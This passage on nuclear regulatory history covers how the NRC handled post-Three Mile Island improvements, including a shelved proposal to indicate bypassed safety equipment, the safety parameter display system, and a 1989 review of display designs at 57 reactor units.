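The NRC was less demanding about valves left in the wrong position, like those in TMI-2's emergency feedwater lines. It considered making older plants install a system to show when safety equipment was bypassed or out of action. Its analysts assumed that this would reduce operator error by about 2 percent on average, but that figure was little more than a guess, and they acknowledged that the real benefit could be very different. They estimated that installation would cost $644,500 per plant. The NRC gave the proposal medium priority and closed it with no new requirements.

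The safety parameter display system was the most visible addition. It brings together the readings that show whether the core is being cooled, whether the cooling system is intact, and whether the reactor building and its radiation levels are normal, so operators do not have to collect them from around the room. The NRC let each plant negotiate its own timetable for the post-accident improvements, but said work on the other improvements should not delay this display.

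When NRC staff evaluated the displays at 57 reactor units, they found that a large percentage of the designs did not meet the requirements. In 1989 the agency sent plant owners a report that described some acceptable designs, the features it had rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them.
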